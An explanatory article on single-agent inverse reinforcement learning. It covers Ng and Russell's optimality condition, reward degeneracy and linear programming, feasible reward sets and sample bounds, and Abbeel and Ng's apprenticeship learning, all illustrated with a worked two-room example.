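# Single-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Its Extension to Several Agents

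## What problem does inverse reinforcement learning solve?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, and the agent tries to maximise the total it collects. The name also refers to algorithms for solving this problem.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer specifies a reward and a program learns by trial and error how to earn it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works in the other direction, inferring the reward from examples of behaviour. This helps when the reward is hard to specify. Chess is easy: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Most tasks are harder. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway.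 A designer might give +1 to any action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the car beside it, and −1 to any action that does the opposite. But this reward leaves out merging a safe distance behind one car without cutting in too close ahead of the next. The designer has to weigh each such addition against the others, often by trial and error. Recordings of human drivers making this merge already exist, so IRL infers the reward from them instead.

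### Markov decision processes, values and policies

Most of this work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice by one agent. An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. R(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s, though many authors let the reward depend on the state alone. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as the same reward now. With discounting, even an endless stream of rewards has a finite total.

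A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function V measures how good it is to be in a state if the agent follows that policy from then on:

V(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

Here E stands for the average over everything that chance decides, both in the transitions and in the policy. The action-value function Q measures a single departure from the policy. The agent takes some action a now, whatever the policy recommends, and goes back to the policy afterwards:

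Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over all next states s′

An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy beats in any state. Its value function V⋆ satisfies Bellman's equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V⋆(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′) ]

The equation has exactly one solution, even though V⋆ appears on both sides. Rawat and Rust (2026) give the standard reason in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If any two guesses at V⋆ are put through the right-hand side, the gap between the results is at most γ times the original gap. Repeating this step from any starting guess therefore converges to V⋆, although slowly when γ is close to 1. Once V⋆ is known, the best action in each state is whichever one attains the maximum.

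Finding the best policy for a given reward is the forward problem. Many IRL algorithms have to solve it once for each reward they try, which accounts for much of their computation.

### Two rooms and two buttons

In one example, an agent moves between two rooms, Left and Right. From either room, button 1 always leads to Left and button 2 always leads to Right. The agent receives a reward of x for each step in Left and y for each step in Right, and the discount factor is 0.9. It starts in Left and always presses button 2. In IRL, the observed agent is called the "expert", whether or not it acts optimally.

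In Right, the expert collects y, presses button 2 and is still in Right one step later. So V(Right) = y + 0.9 V(Right), which gives V(Right) = 10y. From Left, the expert collects x once, then moves to Right and stays there, so V(Left) = x + 0.9 × 10y = x + 9y.

Suppose the expert presses button 1 once in Left, then returns to its usual behavior. It collects x and stays in Left, so the Q value is Q(Left, button 1) = x + 0.9(x + 9y) = 1.9x + 8.1y. If the reward is 0 in Left and 1 in Right, V(Left) is 9 and this Q value is 8.1, so the wasted step reduces the expert's total discounted reward by 0.9.

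### The inverse problem

The arithmetic above treated x and y as known, but in IRL they are unknown. The learner, the program that infers the reward, receives the MDP without its reward function and evidence of how the expert behaves. It must find a reward that explains this behaviour. In the strictest sense, a reward explains a policy if it makes that policy optimal, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still states the problem this way. Many rewards can meet this condition, including a reward of zero everywhere, so every IRL algorithm needs another principle for choosing among them.

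Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998 as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and of its sensory inputs, and a model of its physical environment. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Russell, presented the first algorithms for the Markov decision process (MDP) version of the problem.

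Related ideas are older than inverse reinforcement learning. In control theory, *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) traces inverse optimal control to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman found a necessary and sufficient condition for a linear control rule to be optimal in a problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In econometrics, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, as the solution to the problem of when best to replace an engine.

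The learner sometimes has the expert's whole policy, but more often it has demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions. Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms assume the whole policy. The third works from a finite set of recordings, which they regard as the more realistic case. A policy can contain much more information than demonstrations, because it also covers states that the expert never enters. In the two-room example, an expert that starts in Left reveals its choice in both rooms within two steps. If it starts in Right, it stays there, and no recording, however long, shows what it would do in Left.

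### Explaining an agent and training a new one

One of the two uses Ng and Russell had in mind for inverse reinforcement learning is to explain the behavior of an agent that already exists. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give the examples of foraging bees and singing birds, where a biologist wants to know which trade-offs the animal is making.

A model that explains behaviour can also be used to predict it. Arora and Doshi report that researchers have tried to forecast the routes of taxi drivers and the movements of pedestrians this way. Economists want to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried, which is harder. Rawat and Rust describe the case of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has varied so little that past data could hardly show what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences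 of Danish car owners under the existing tax and then computed how the same owners would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Their method belongs to structural econometrics, but it follows the logic of IRL by inferring what people want and then solving the forward problem again in a changed environment.

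The other use is to train a new agent. In an early success that drew attention to the field, researchers recorded an expert helicopter pilot and inferred the pilot's preferences over 24 features. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning on the inferred reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its recommended routes improved by 16 to 24 per cent on a global measure of route quality.

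These uses call for different standards of success. Training an agent may not require the exact reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. A biologist studying bees does need the correct reward, because two different rewards that lead to the same flights between flowers are still different explanations of what the bee is seeking, and at most one can be right.

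Success is hard to measure, even in training. Counting the states in which the learned policy differs from the expert's can mislead, since one wrong action at a critical moment may ruin the task. Arora and Doshi prefer inverse learning error, which is the difference between the value of the expert's policy and the value of the policy the learner derives from its inferred reward, both computed from the true reward. This requires knowing the true reward, so in practice experimenters use it in tests where they chose the reward themselves.

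### Why not simply copy the expert?

Behavioural cloning is a simpler option for anyone who only wants a new agent. It trains a policy directly on the recordings by supervised learning, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the label. It does not infer a reward, and it does not require transition probabilities or a solution to the forward problem. Rawat and Rust point out that it also does not assume the expert's actions are good.

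A clone explains little because it only reproduces what the expert does. When cloning is used for training, the result is weak in states that the recordings do not cover. This was an early problem for ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from human driving. Human drivers seldom stray far from their path, so the recordings contained almost nothing about how to get back to it.

Copying the expert's policy can also fail when the environment changes. Suppose somebody rewires the two rooms so that button 1 now leads to Right and button 2 to Left. A clone of the expert still presses button 2 and ends up in Left. A learner that has inferred that Right gives more reward than Left can solve the forward problem for the new wiring and press button 1. Russell argued for this reason that a reward function transfers more readily than a policy. Ng and Russell added that the reward is often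 "a much more parsimonious description of behavior". A policy needs an entry for every state, while the reward behind it may need only a handful of numbers.

Rawat and Rust cite a self-driving experiment by Yiren Lu and colleagues (2023), in which adding reinforcement learning to imitation led to 38 per cent fewer safety failures than imitation alone. This is good evidence that adding a reward signal to imitation helps, but weaker evidence for IRL, because the gain did not depend on inferring the reward from the demonstrations. An inferred reward can also fail in a new environment if the learner has mixed up what the expert wants with how the old environment worked.

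### What the standard setting assumes

The inference from behaviour to reward is only as good as the assumptions that connect them. In the standard setting there are five.

- There is one decision-maker. Whatever happens next results from the expert's action and from chance.
- The transition rules do not react strategically. The same action in the same state always has the same odds of leading to each next state, no matter what policy the expert follows.
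- The learner knows the transition probabilities or can sample from them. Slides from Brown University (2024) put the requirement practically: the learner knows enough to solve the MDP once it has the reward. Some methods make do with recorded transitions, but Rawat and Rust warn that these methods still assume something about the expert, namely that its beliefs about what its actions will lead to are accurate.
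- The reward is fixed. The expert wants the same things at the end of the recordings as at the beginning. Most methods also take the discount factor as known.
- The expert chooses optimally, or nearly so, by its own reward.

Arora and Doshi's definition adds that the learner observes the demonstrations perfectly, with no gaps or errors in the record.

Real data contradict the assumption of optimal choice more clearly than the other assumptions. In most MDPs, each state has a single best action, so an optimal expert would always act the same way in the same state, but people don't. Rawat and Rust observe that AlphaZero beats every human at chess, so even grandmasters cannot be perfect optimisers. Most methods therefore assume only that the expert is "nearly optimal", and their results depend heavily on how they define "nearly".

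Single-agent inverse reinforcement learning assumes one decision-maker and transition rules that do not react to how the expert behaves. Both assumptions can fail when there are other agents. In chess, the next position depends on the opponent's reply as well as the expert's move, and an opponent who adapts to the expert's way of playing changes the probability that a move leads to a given position.

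## Which rewards make the observed behaviour optimal?

The inverse problem is easiest when the learner knows the expert's whole policy and the exact transition probabilities, and can assume that the expert is optimal. For this case, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives a description of every reward that makes the policy optimal, and later theory builds on this result.

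### Ng and Russell's condition

Suppose the MDP has N states and the reward depends only on the state. The reward is then a list of N numbers, R, and the values of the states under the expert's policy form another list, V. For each action a, the transition probabilities form an N × N table P_a, whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that a leads from s to s′. Multiplying P_a by V gives, for each state, the average value of the next state when the agent takes action a.

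To keep the notation short, suppose also that the expert takes the same action, a₁, everywhere. This loses no generality, because one can relabel the actions in each state so that whatever the expert does there has the name a₁. The expert collects the reward of its present state and then the discounted value of the next one:

V = R + γ P_a₁ V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R

Here I is the identity table, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1. It equals I + γP_a₁ + γ²P_a₁² + …, so its entry in row s and column s′ is the discounted number of visits the expert makes to s′ after starting in s.

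By Bellman's equation, the expert is optimal exactly when no other action beats a₁ in any state:

R + γ P_a₁ V ≥ R + γ P_a V, for every other action a

R appears on both sides and drops out, and so does the positive factor γ. Substituting the expression for V leaves Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every other action a

The inequality must hold in every row, meaning in every state. It requires a₁ to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to, if the expert returns to its usual behaviour afterwards. Checking single departures is enough because, if none of them increases the value of any state, V satisfies Bellman's equation, which has only one solution. With N states and k actions, there are N(k − 1) inequalities, all linear in R. The derivation treats the tables P_a as fixed whatever the expert does, so several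 agents who respond to one another need a different condition.

In the two-room example, Left was worth x + 9y to the expert and Right was worth 10y. Pressing button 2 (to Right) instead of button 1 (to Left) therefore gains 10y − (x + 9y) = y − x from either room, so both inequalities reduce to y ≥ x. The expert's behaviour is optimal exactly when the reward in Right is at least as high as the reward in Left.

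### Why zero always passes

If the reward is the same constant c in every state, whether zero or not, every state is worth c/(1 − γ). No action can lead anywhere better, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. If a reward makes the expert's policy optimal, adding a constant to it or multiplying it by a positive number gives another reward that does too. In the two rooms, the pairs (0, 1), (5, 6) and (−300, 700) therefore explain the expert equally well.

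Requiring strict inequalities, so that the expert's policy is the only optimal one, rules out zero and the other constant rewards. This doesn't help much, because rewards arbitrarily close to zero still satisfy the inequalities, as Skanda Vaidyanath explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a walk-through of the paper. For example, a reward of 0 in Left and 0.000001 in Right makes button 2 the only optimal choice.

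Adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number is harmless, since neither changes what the agent prefers. In the two rooms, the only other ambiguity is that constant rewards also explain the expert, because any reward with y above x is a constant plus a positive multiple of "0 in Left, 1 in Right". Larger environments leave more ambiguity. If we add a third room, Attic, with reward z, and a button 3 that leads there from anywhere, and the expert still presses button 2, the condition becomes y ≥ x and y ≥ z. This doesn't restrict x relative to z, because the expert never had to choose between Left and Attic. If somebody then locks the door to Right, a new agent would go to Left under some of the rewards that explain the expert and to Attic under others.

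### Choosing one reward by linear programming

Ng and Russell called the existence of many such rewards "degeneracy", and they proposed to deal with it by choosing the reward that separates the expert's policy most clearly from its competitors. They put this as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which both the objective and the constraints are linear:

maximise Σ over states s of the minimum, over a ≠ a₁, of [(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R](s), minus λ Σ |R(s)|

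subject to the condition above, and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state

The first sum adds up the expert's advantage over the next-best action across all states. It leaves out the factor γ, which would only change the scale. The second sum penalises the size of the rewards, with a user-chosen weight λ. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* compares this penalty to regularisation in supervised learning, since it keeps the reward simple and tends to leave only a few states with nonzero rewards. Without the bound R_max, the objective could grow without limit when λ is small, because doubling every reward doubles the objective. The minimum and the absolute values are not linear, but a standard trick replaces each with an extra variable and a few inequalities.

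For the two rooms the program is small enough to solve by hand. The advantage is y − x in each room, so the objective is

2(y − x) − λ(|x| + |y|)

Raising y one unit above zero adds 2 to the objective and subtracts λ, and so does lowering x one unit below zero. If λ is below 2, the best choice is y = R_max and x = −R_max, the largest contrast that the bound allows. If λ is above 2, any departure from zero lowers the objective, so the best reward is zero in both rooms, which is the useless solution that the program was meant to avoid. If λ is exactly 2, all rewards with x ≤ 0 ≤ y tie.

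A threshold of this kind exists in every problem. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derived a formula for it using subgradients, which generalise slopes to points where a function has a kink. Let J be the negative of the summed advantage. Each subgradient of J at R = 0 has a largest entry in absolute value, and the threshold is the smallest of these largest values. In the two rooms J is −2(y − x), its slopes are 2 and −2, and the formula gives 2. In practice they recommend searching by bisection, which means solving the program for some λ, lowering λ if the reward is zero and raising it if not, and stopping just below the threshold, where the reward is as sparse as it can be without being zero everywhere.

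The two-room example can't show a sparse solution, because its rewards jump from full contrast to all zeros as λ increases. With Attic added, the objective is 3(y − max(x, z)) − λ(|x| + |y| + |z|). For λ below 1.5, Right gets R_max and the other two rooms get −R_max. Between 1.5 and 3, Right still gets R_max but the others get zero, because the penalty for lowering x and z together now exceeds the gain. Above 3, all rewards are zero. The middle solution looks the most sensible, and following the advice to set λ just below the point where all rewards become zero would produce it.

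But all three answers give Left and Attic the same reward, although nothing in the expert's behaviour shows that it is indifferent between them. They are equal because the objective counts only the next-best action, so lowering one room's reward below the other's adds a penalty and gains nothing. The bound also affects the answer. Zhu and colleagues note that a user who knows the reward is never negative can require it to lie between 0 and R_max. In the two rooms with λ below 2, this changes the answer from (−R_max, R_max) to (0, R_max) for the same behaviour. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, teaches a version that adds up the advantage over every alternative action, not just the next-best one, which moves the three-room thresholds from 1.5 and 3 to 3 and 6. The objective alone determines which reward is chosen from the set that the behaviour allows.

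Ng and Russell acknowledged this and described their criteria as heuristics, but the linear program is reliable. A solver always finds the best attainable value of the objective, although it may have to choose among tied solutions, as at λ = 2 in the two rooms. Zhu and colleagues point out that most later formulations of IRL are nonconvex, so a solver can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, and two runs can end in different places. They worry about this in neuroscience and psychology, where researchers may build further experiments on an inferred reward.

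### Large state spaces and recorded behaviour

The program above needs one number for each state, which is impossible when the states form a continuum, such as the positions and speeds of a car. Ng and Russell's second algorithm restricts the reward to a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s)

The designer supplies the feature functions φ, and the learner finds the weights α. A value is a discounted sum of rewards, so it is linear in the same weights. If Vᵢ is the value of the expert's policy when φᵢ is the whole reward, then V = α₁V₁ + … + α_dV_d. The optimality condition therefore stays linear in α, so linear programming still works.

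There is now an inequality for each of infinitely many states, so Ng and Russell sample a large but finite number of states and check only those. The features may also be too crude for any choice of weights to make the expert optimal, so Ng and Russell make the constraints soft. Where the expert's action has an advantage of u over the best alternative, they add u to the objective if u is positive and 2u if it is negative. A state in which the expert seems to choose badly therefore counts double against the reward but doesn't rule it out.

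The third algorithm uses recordings of the expert, a simulator and a method of solving the forward problem, but needs neither the expert's policy nor the transition tables. It assumes that every recording starts in the same state s₀. (An MDP with several possible starting states can meet this assumption if an extra state is added before them.) The learner estimates each V_i(s₀) by averaging the discounted feature totals in the recordings. It then generates a random policy, runs it in the simulator and estimates the same quantities for it. A linear program finds the weights that put the expert furthest ahead of this policy, with the same double penalty where the expert comes out behind. The learner solves the forward problem for the resulting reward to get a new policy, then repeats the process, comparing the expert with all the policies found so far. It stops when the user is satisfied with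 the reward.

Suppose the expert in the two rooms starts in Left, and the first competitor is the policy that always presses button 1. The expert's total is x + 9y and the competitor's is 10x, so the difference is 9(y − x). If the weights must lie between −1 and 1, the program returns x = −1 and y = 1. The expert's own policy is the best one for that reward, so further rounds don't change the result.

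This test is weaker than the original condition because it compares the total rewards of whole policies from one starting point instead of checking each action in each state. It also requires solving the forward problem again in every round. Parr considered the algorithm an important first step, but not very practical or efficient.

### The experiments

Ng and Russell demonstrated their algorithms on small problems for which they had chosen the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, Shaz-5's replication on GitHub, describes the set-ups. In the first, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from the lower left corner to the upper right. It moves in the four compass directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Only one square carries a reward. The replication recovered a reward close to the true one. A figure from the original paper, reproduced in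 The Gradient, shows the estimate becoming simpler as λ rises.

The second problem was the "mountain car", a standard exercise in which a car must reach the top of a hill. The true reward is −1 for each step until it arrives. The state is the car's position and velocity, but the learner could build its reward only from the position, using 26 bell-shaped functions. In the replication, this was enough to capture the structure of the true reward. The third problem tested the sampling algorithm on a continuous version of the grid, a unit square in which each action moves the agent 0.2 in the intended direction, plus some noise. The true reward is 1 in a small square at the upper right and 0 elsewhere. Shaz-5 reports "reasonable solutions" for this problem.

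These tests suit the method because the expert is optimal and the true reward in both grids is zero almost everywhere, which is the pattern the penalty favours. More recently, Zhu and colleagues ran the linear program on a larger 16 × 16 grid with five actions, R_max at 100 and λ at 2. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match up to scaling and a random reward would score about 0. The optimal policy for the recovered reward agreed with the expert's in 94 per cent of states. The constraints force the expert's policy to be optimal under the recovered reward, so the other 6 per cent are presumably states in which several actions tie. The computation took 1.65 seconds, whereas Zhu and colleagues say other IRL methods usually need minutes for a problem of that size.

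Zhu and colleagues also tried a case in which the original program fails. A "greedy snake" on a 48 × 48 grid chases a reward that jumps to a random square each time the snake reaches it. Over a long recording, the snake sometimes goes left from a square and later goes right from the same square. No fixed reward makes both moves uniquely best, so the program tends to return zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues cut the recording at each jump, imposed the condition only on the states that the snake visited in each piece, and solved for one reward per piece. The highest inferred reward was in the correct square every time, across 48 jumps and 2,022 moves. However, they gave the learner the times of the jumps, which an experimenter working with real animals would also have to estimate.

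### A formula for every feasible reward

Ng and Russell's condition is a test: given a reward, it determines whether the reward explains the expert. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, turned it into a recipe that generates all such rewards. They call the collection the feasible reward set, and they let the reward depend on the action as well as the state. A reward r is feasible exactly when it has the form

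r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − ζ(s, a) · 1[the expert never takes a in s]

for some function V of the state and some function ζ that is never negative. The last factor is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

V can be any function, and it becomes the value function of the expert's policy under r. The first two terms depend on the environment but not on the expert. They are potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and by themselves they make every action in a state equally good. For an action the expert avoids, the last term subtracts ζ(s, a), the amount the expert would lose by taking that action once. The term is zero for actions the expert takes, since an optimal expert loses nothing by them. If ζ is strictly positive for all the avoided actions, the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

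The formula reproduces the earlier result for the two rooms. Setting V(Left) = x + 9y and V(Right) = 10y gives a reward of x for pressing button 2 in Left and y for pressing it in Right. For button 1 to earn the same x and y, ζ has to be 0.9(y − x) in both rooms. Since ζ cannot be negative, y must be at least x. If the reward may depend on the button, the set of possible rewards is much larger. A reward on state-action pairs has four entries here, and the formula has four free numbers, two from V and two from ζ. The expert's behaviour only requires that the two ζ values not be negative, and it does not restrict the two V values.

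The same count holds in general. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, V has one entry per state and ζ has one per avoided action, which together give as many free numbers as there are state-action pairs. Watching such an expert, even forever, only rules out regions of the space of rewards and doesn't determine any single entry of the reward. An expert that takes different actions in the same state at different times is more informative, because those actions must then be equal in value.

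### Estimating the set from samples

So far the transition probabilities and the expert's policy have been known. When the learner has to estimate them from samples, small errors in the estimates cause errors in the feasible set, and we need to know how large those errors are.

Metelli and colleagues count two sets as close if every reward in the true set has a near neighbour in the estimated set, and every reward in the estimated set has a near neighbour in the true one. The Hausdorff distance makes this exact: it is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. Their formula shows where the error comes from. Take a feasible reward, keep its V and ζ, and swap in the estimated transitions and policy. The entry for (s, a) then moves by at most

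γ |Σ (T(s′ | s, a) − T̂(s′ | s, a)) V(s′)|, plus ζ(s, a) if the learner wrongly believes that the expert takes a in s

where T̂ is the estimate of T. In the two rooms with rewards 0 and 1, Left is worth 9 and Right 10. If the learner wrongly estimates that button 2 fails to leave Left 5 per cent of the time, the reward for pressing it there moves by 0.9 × 0.05 × (10 − 9) = 0.045. Errors in the transitions matter more when the states that the learner confuses differ more in value.

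The part that depends on the policy is not symmetrical. The learner needs to identify only one of the expert's actions in each state to find a neighbour for every true reward, but it must identify all of them to find a true neighbour for every estimated reward. The two requirements are the same if the expert always takes the same action in a given state.

For their sample bounds, Metelli and colleagues measured the error by its effect on optimal action values. The learner takes samples in a source environment and will use the reward in a target environment whose transitions it knows. An estimate is good enough if two requirements hold with probability at least 1 − δ. First, for a chosen reward in the true set, some reward in the estimated set must give optimal action values in the target within ε of those of the chosen reward. Second, the same must hold for a chosen reward in the estimated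 set and some reward in the true set. Without the second requirement, a learner could satisfy the first perfectly by declaring every reward feasible.

The most convenient way to gather data is with a generative model, a simulator that the learner can query about any state and action in any order. Each answer consists of a sampled next state and the expert's choice in the queried state. Metelli and colleagues showed that if the learner spreads its queries evenly and the expert is deterministic, it needs no more than about

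γ² R_max² / ((1 − γ′)² (1 − γ)² ε²)

queries for each state-action pair, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here γ is the discount factor in the source and γ′ the one in the target. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of queries. Patience is more expensive still. With R_max = 1, ε = 0.1 and both discount factors at 0.9, the expression comes to 810,000 queries per pair, and with both at 0.99 it comes to nearly 10 billion. These are guarantees for the worst case. A learner that knew the two rooms to be deterministic would need one query per pair.

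Their algorithm TRAVEL does better by using the error formula to decide where to sample next. Its bound for a pair is the smaller of the expression above and a second one that is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between action a and the best action in the same state. A clearly bad action needs few samples, because a small error about it won't change what the agent does. Both bounds assume that every reward feasible in the source is also feasible in the target. Metelli and colleagues think this assumption is unavoidable in their setting, since watching an expert choose an action shows that the action is optimal but not how much worse the others are. It is a strong assumption, and the example of three rooms with a locked door violates it.

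According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), which reviews this literature, a 2023 follow-up by Metelli and colleagues contains the first minimax lower bound for the generative model, a number of samples below which every algorithm fails on some problem. The same work contains an algorithm, US-IRL, whose sample requirements match that bound. With a generative model, there is therefore little room for improvement in the worst case, and further reductions in the number of samples have to come from easy features of particular problems, as with TRAVEL.

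A generative model isn't always available, because a robot, for example, can't jump straight to any state it wants to sample. Lindner and colleagues studied active exploration, in which the learner has to travel through the environment to reach those states. The most restricted case is offline data, where the learner has a fixed batch of recordings and can't collect more. If the batch omits certain actions, the learner may be unable to determine the feasible set, however large the batch is. *Reward Compatibility* describes two responses to this problem. Lazzati and colleagues replaced the feasible set with two sets that the learner can determine from the data, one contained in it and one containing it, and proved that no learnable sets fit more tightly. Zhao and colleagues worked instead with the mapping from value and advantage functions to rewards, which is in effect the formula with V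 and ζ and produces the feasible set.

The two-room example shows why a pair of sets is the natural answer. Suppose the batch contains only the expert's recordings, so nobody has pressed button 1. If button 1 leads to Left with probability p, the expert's advantage from pressing button 2 is p(y − x). Rewards with y ≥ x make the expert's behaviour optimal whatever p is, so they form the inner set. If p is zero, both buttons do the same thing and every reward makes the behaviour optimal, so the outer set contains all rewards. More recordings of the same expert won't bring the inner and outer sets closer.

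The number of recordings needed to learn the expert's side of the problem is easier to state. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a short argument. Each state the expert ever visits has some probability of appearing in a single recording. Let p now be the smallest of these probabilities. The chance that N independent recordings all miss a particular state is at most (1 − p)ᴺ. With M such states, the chance of missing at least one is at most M(1 − p)ᴺ, which is below δ once N reaches ln(M/δ)/p. For 100 states, a p of 0.01 and a 5 per cent risk of failure, about 760 recordings are enough. This number grows only logarithmically with the number of states, but it is inversely proportional to p, the probability of seeing the rarest state.

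The number of states matters much more for the transitions. Bounds that apply to each state-action pair must be multiplied by the number of pairs. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) found in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that no existing algorithm for estimating the feasible set could handle large state spaces. They turned to linear MDPs, in which a limited number of known features determines the transition probabilities.

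Another recent approach makes the set smaller by adding demonstrators. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use several imperfect experts, each with a stated level of suboptimality. Each level becomes a linear constraint on the reward, and the learner keeps the rewards that satisfy all the constraints. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and they give the exact condition under which it shrinks. They also give two guarantees for recovering the feasible set of a truly optimal expert. One holds even if none of the demonstrators is nearly optimal, provided that together they cover enough of the environment.

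The two rooms illustrate how a bad demonstrator can help. The optimal expert's behaviour shows that y is at least x, but not how much larger it is. Suppose a second demonstrator starts in Left, always presses button 1 and is known to fall short of the best possible total by at most 9. Staying in Left earns 10x and the best policy earns x + 9y, so the shortfall is 9(y − x), and y − x can be at most 1. Observing the optimal expert for longer could not give this upper bound. The bound is only as reliable as the figure of 9, which has to come from outside the demonstrations.

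## Can a learner match the expert without finding its true reward?

No matter how many recordings of an optimal expert we have, more than one reward could explain them, but someone who only wants a new agent may not need to know which is right. Abbeel and Ng therefore stopped trying to recover the reward and looked for a policy that performs about as well as the expert under the expert's own unknown reward. They called this apprenticeship learning, a name that many authors also use for imitation in general.

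### Feature expectations

As in Ng and Russell's algorithm for large state spaces, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of k features of the state s, each between 0 and 1, w is a list of k weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates on average:

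μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ]

Because the reward is linear in the features, the value of a policy π is w·μ(π). In the two-room example, let the features be "in Left" and "in Right", so the weights are the rewards x and y. The expert spends its first step in Left and then stays in Right. Its feature expectations are (1, 9), and its value is x + 9y, as before.

Now suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. For any weights w of length at most 1,

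|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The bars ‖ ‖ denote Euclidean length, and the first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The argument covers the true weights, so the learner falls short of the expert by at most ε without finding out what those weights are. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, which implies a length of at most 1. The proof doesn't require the expert to be optimal. If the features cannot express the true reward exactly, the possible shortfall grows in proportion to the largest error in any state.

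### The max-margin and projection algorithms

The learner estimates μ_E by averaging the discounted feature totals in the recordings. It then has to find a policy that matches the estimate. Abbeel and Ng's first method, the max-margin algorithm, works as follows:

1. Choose any policy and compute its feature expectations, μ⁽⁰⁾.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that put the expert furthest ahead of its closest rival among the policies found so far. Call this lead t.
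3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, solve the forward problem for the reward w·φ to get a new policy.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add them to the list and go back to step 2.

This algorithm closely resembles the third of Ng and Russell's, but it limits the length of w, and its stopping rule comes with a guarantee. The limit turns step 2 from a linear program into a quadratic one, the same problem a support vector machine solves when it separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here, the expert is alone in one group and all the learner's policies are in the other.

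When the algorithm stops, for every possible w, some policy on the list performs at most ε worse than the expert. Which policy does so depends on the true w, which is unknown. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer inspect the policies and pick a good one, and they show that k + 1 candidates are always enough. Alternatively, the learner can mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. A mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its policies' feature expectations, so a second quadratic program can find the mixture whose feature expectations are closest to μ_E.

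The projection algorithm avoids quadratic programming in its main loop. It keeps only one point, μ̄, the feature expectations of a mixture of the policies so far, and uses μ_E − μ̄ as the reward weights. It then solves the forward problem for those weights and moves μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the line through μ̄ and the new policy's feature expectations.

In the two-room example, suppose the first policy always presses button 1. It never leaves Left, so its feature expectations are (10, 0), and the first weight vector is (1, 9) − (10, 0) = (−9, 9). The best policy for a reward of −9 in Left and 9 in Right always presses button 2. Its feature expectations are (1, 9), which match the expert's exactly, so the algorithm stops. The max-margin version does the same with the weights scaled to a length of 1, about (−0.71, 0.71).

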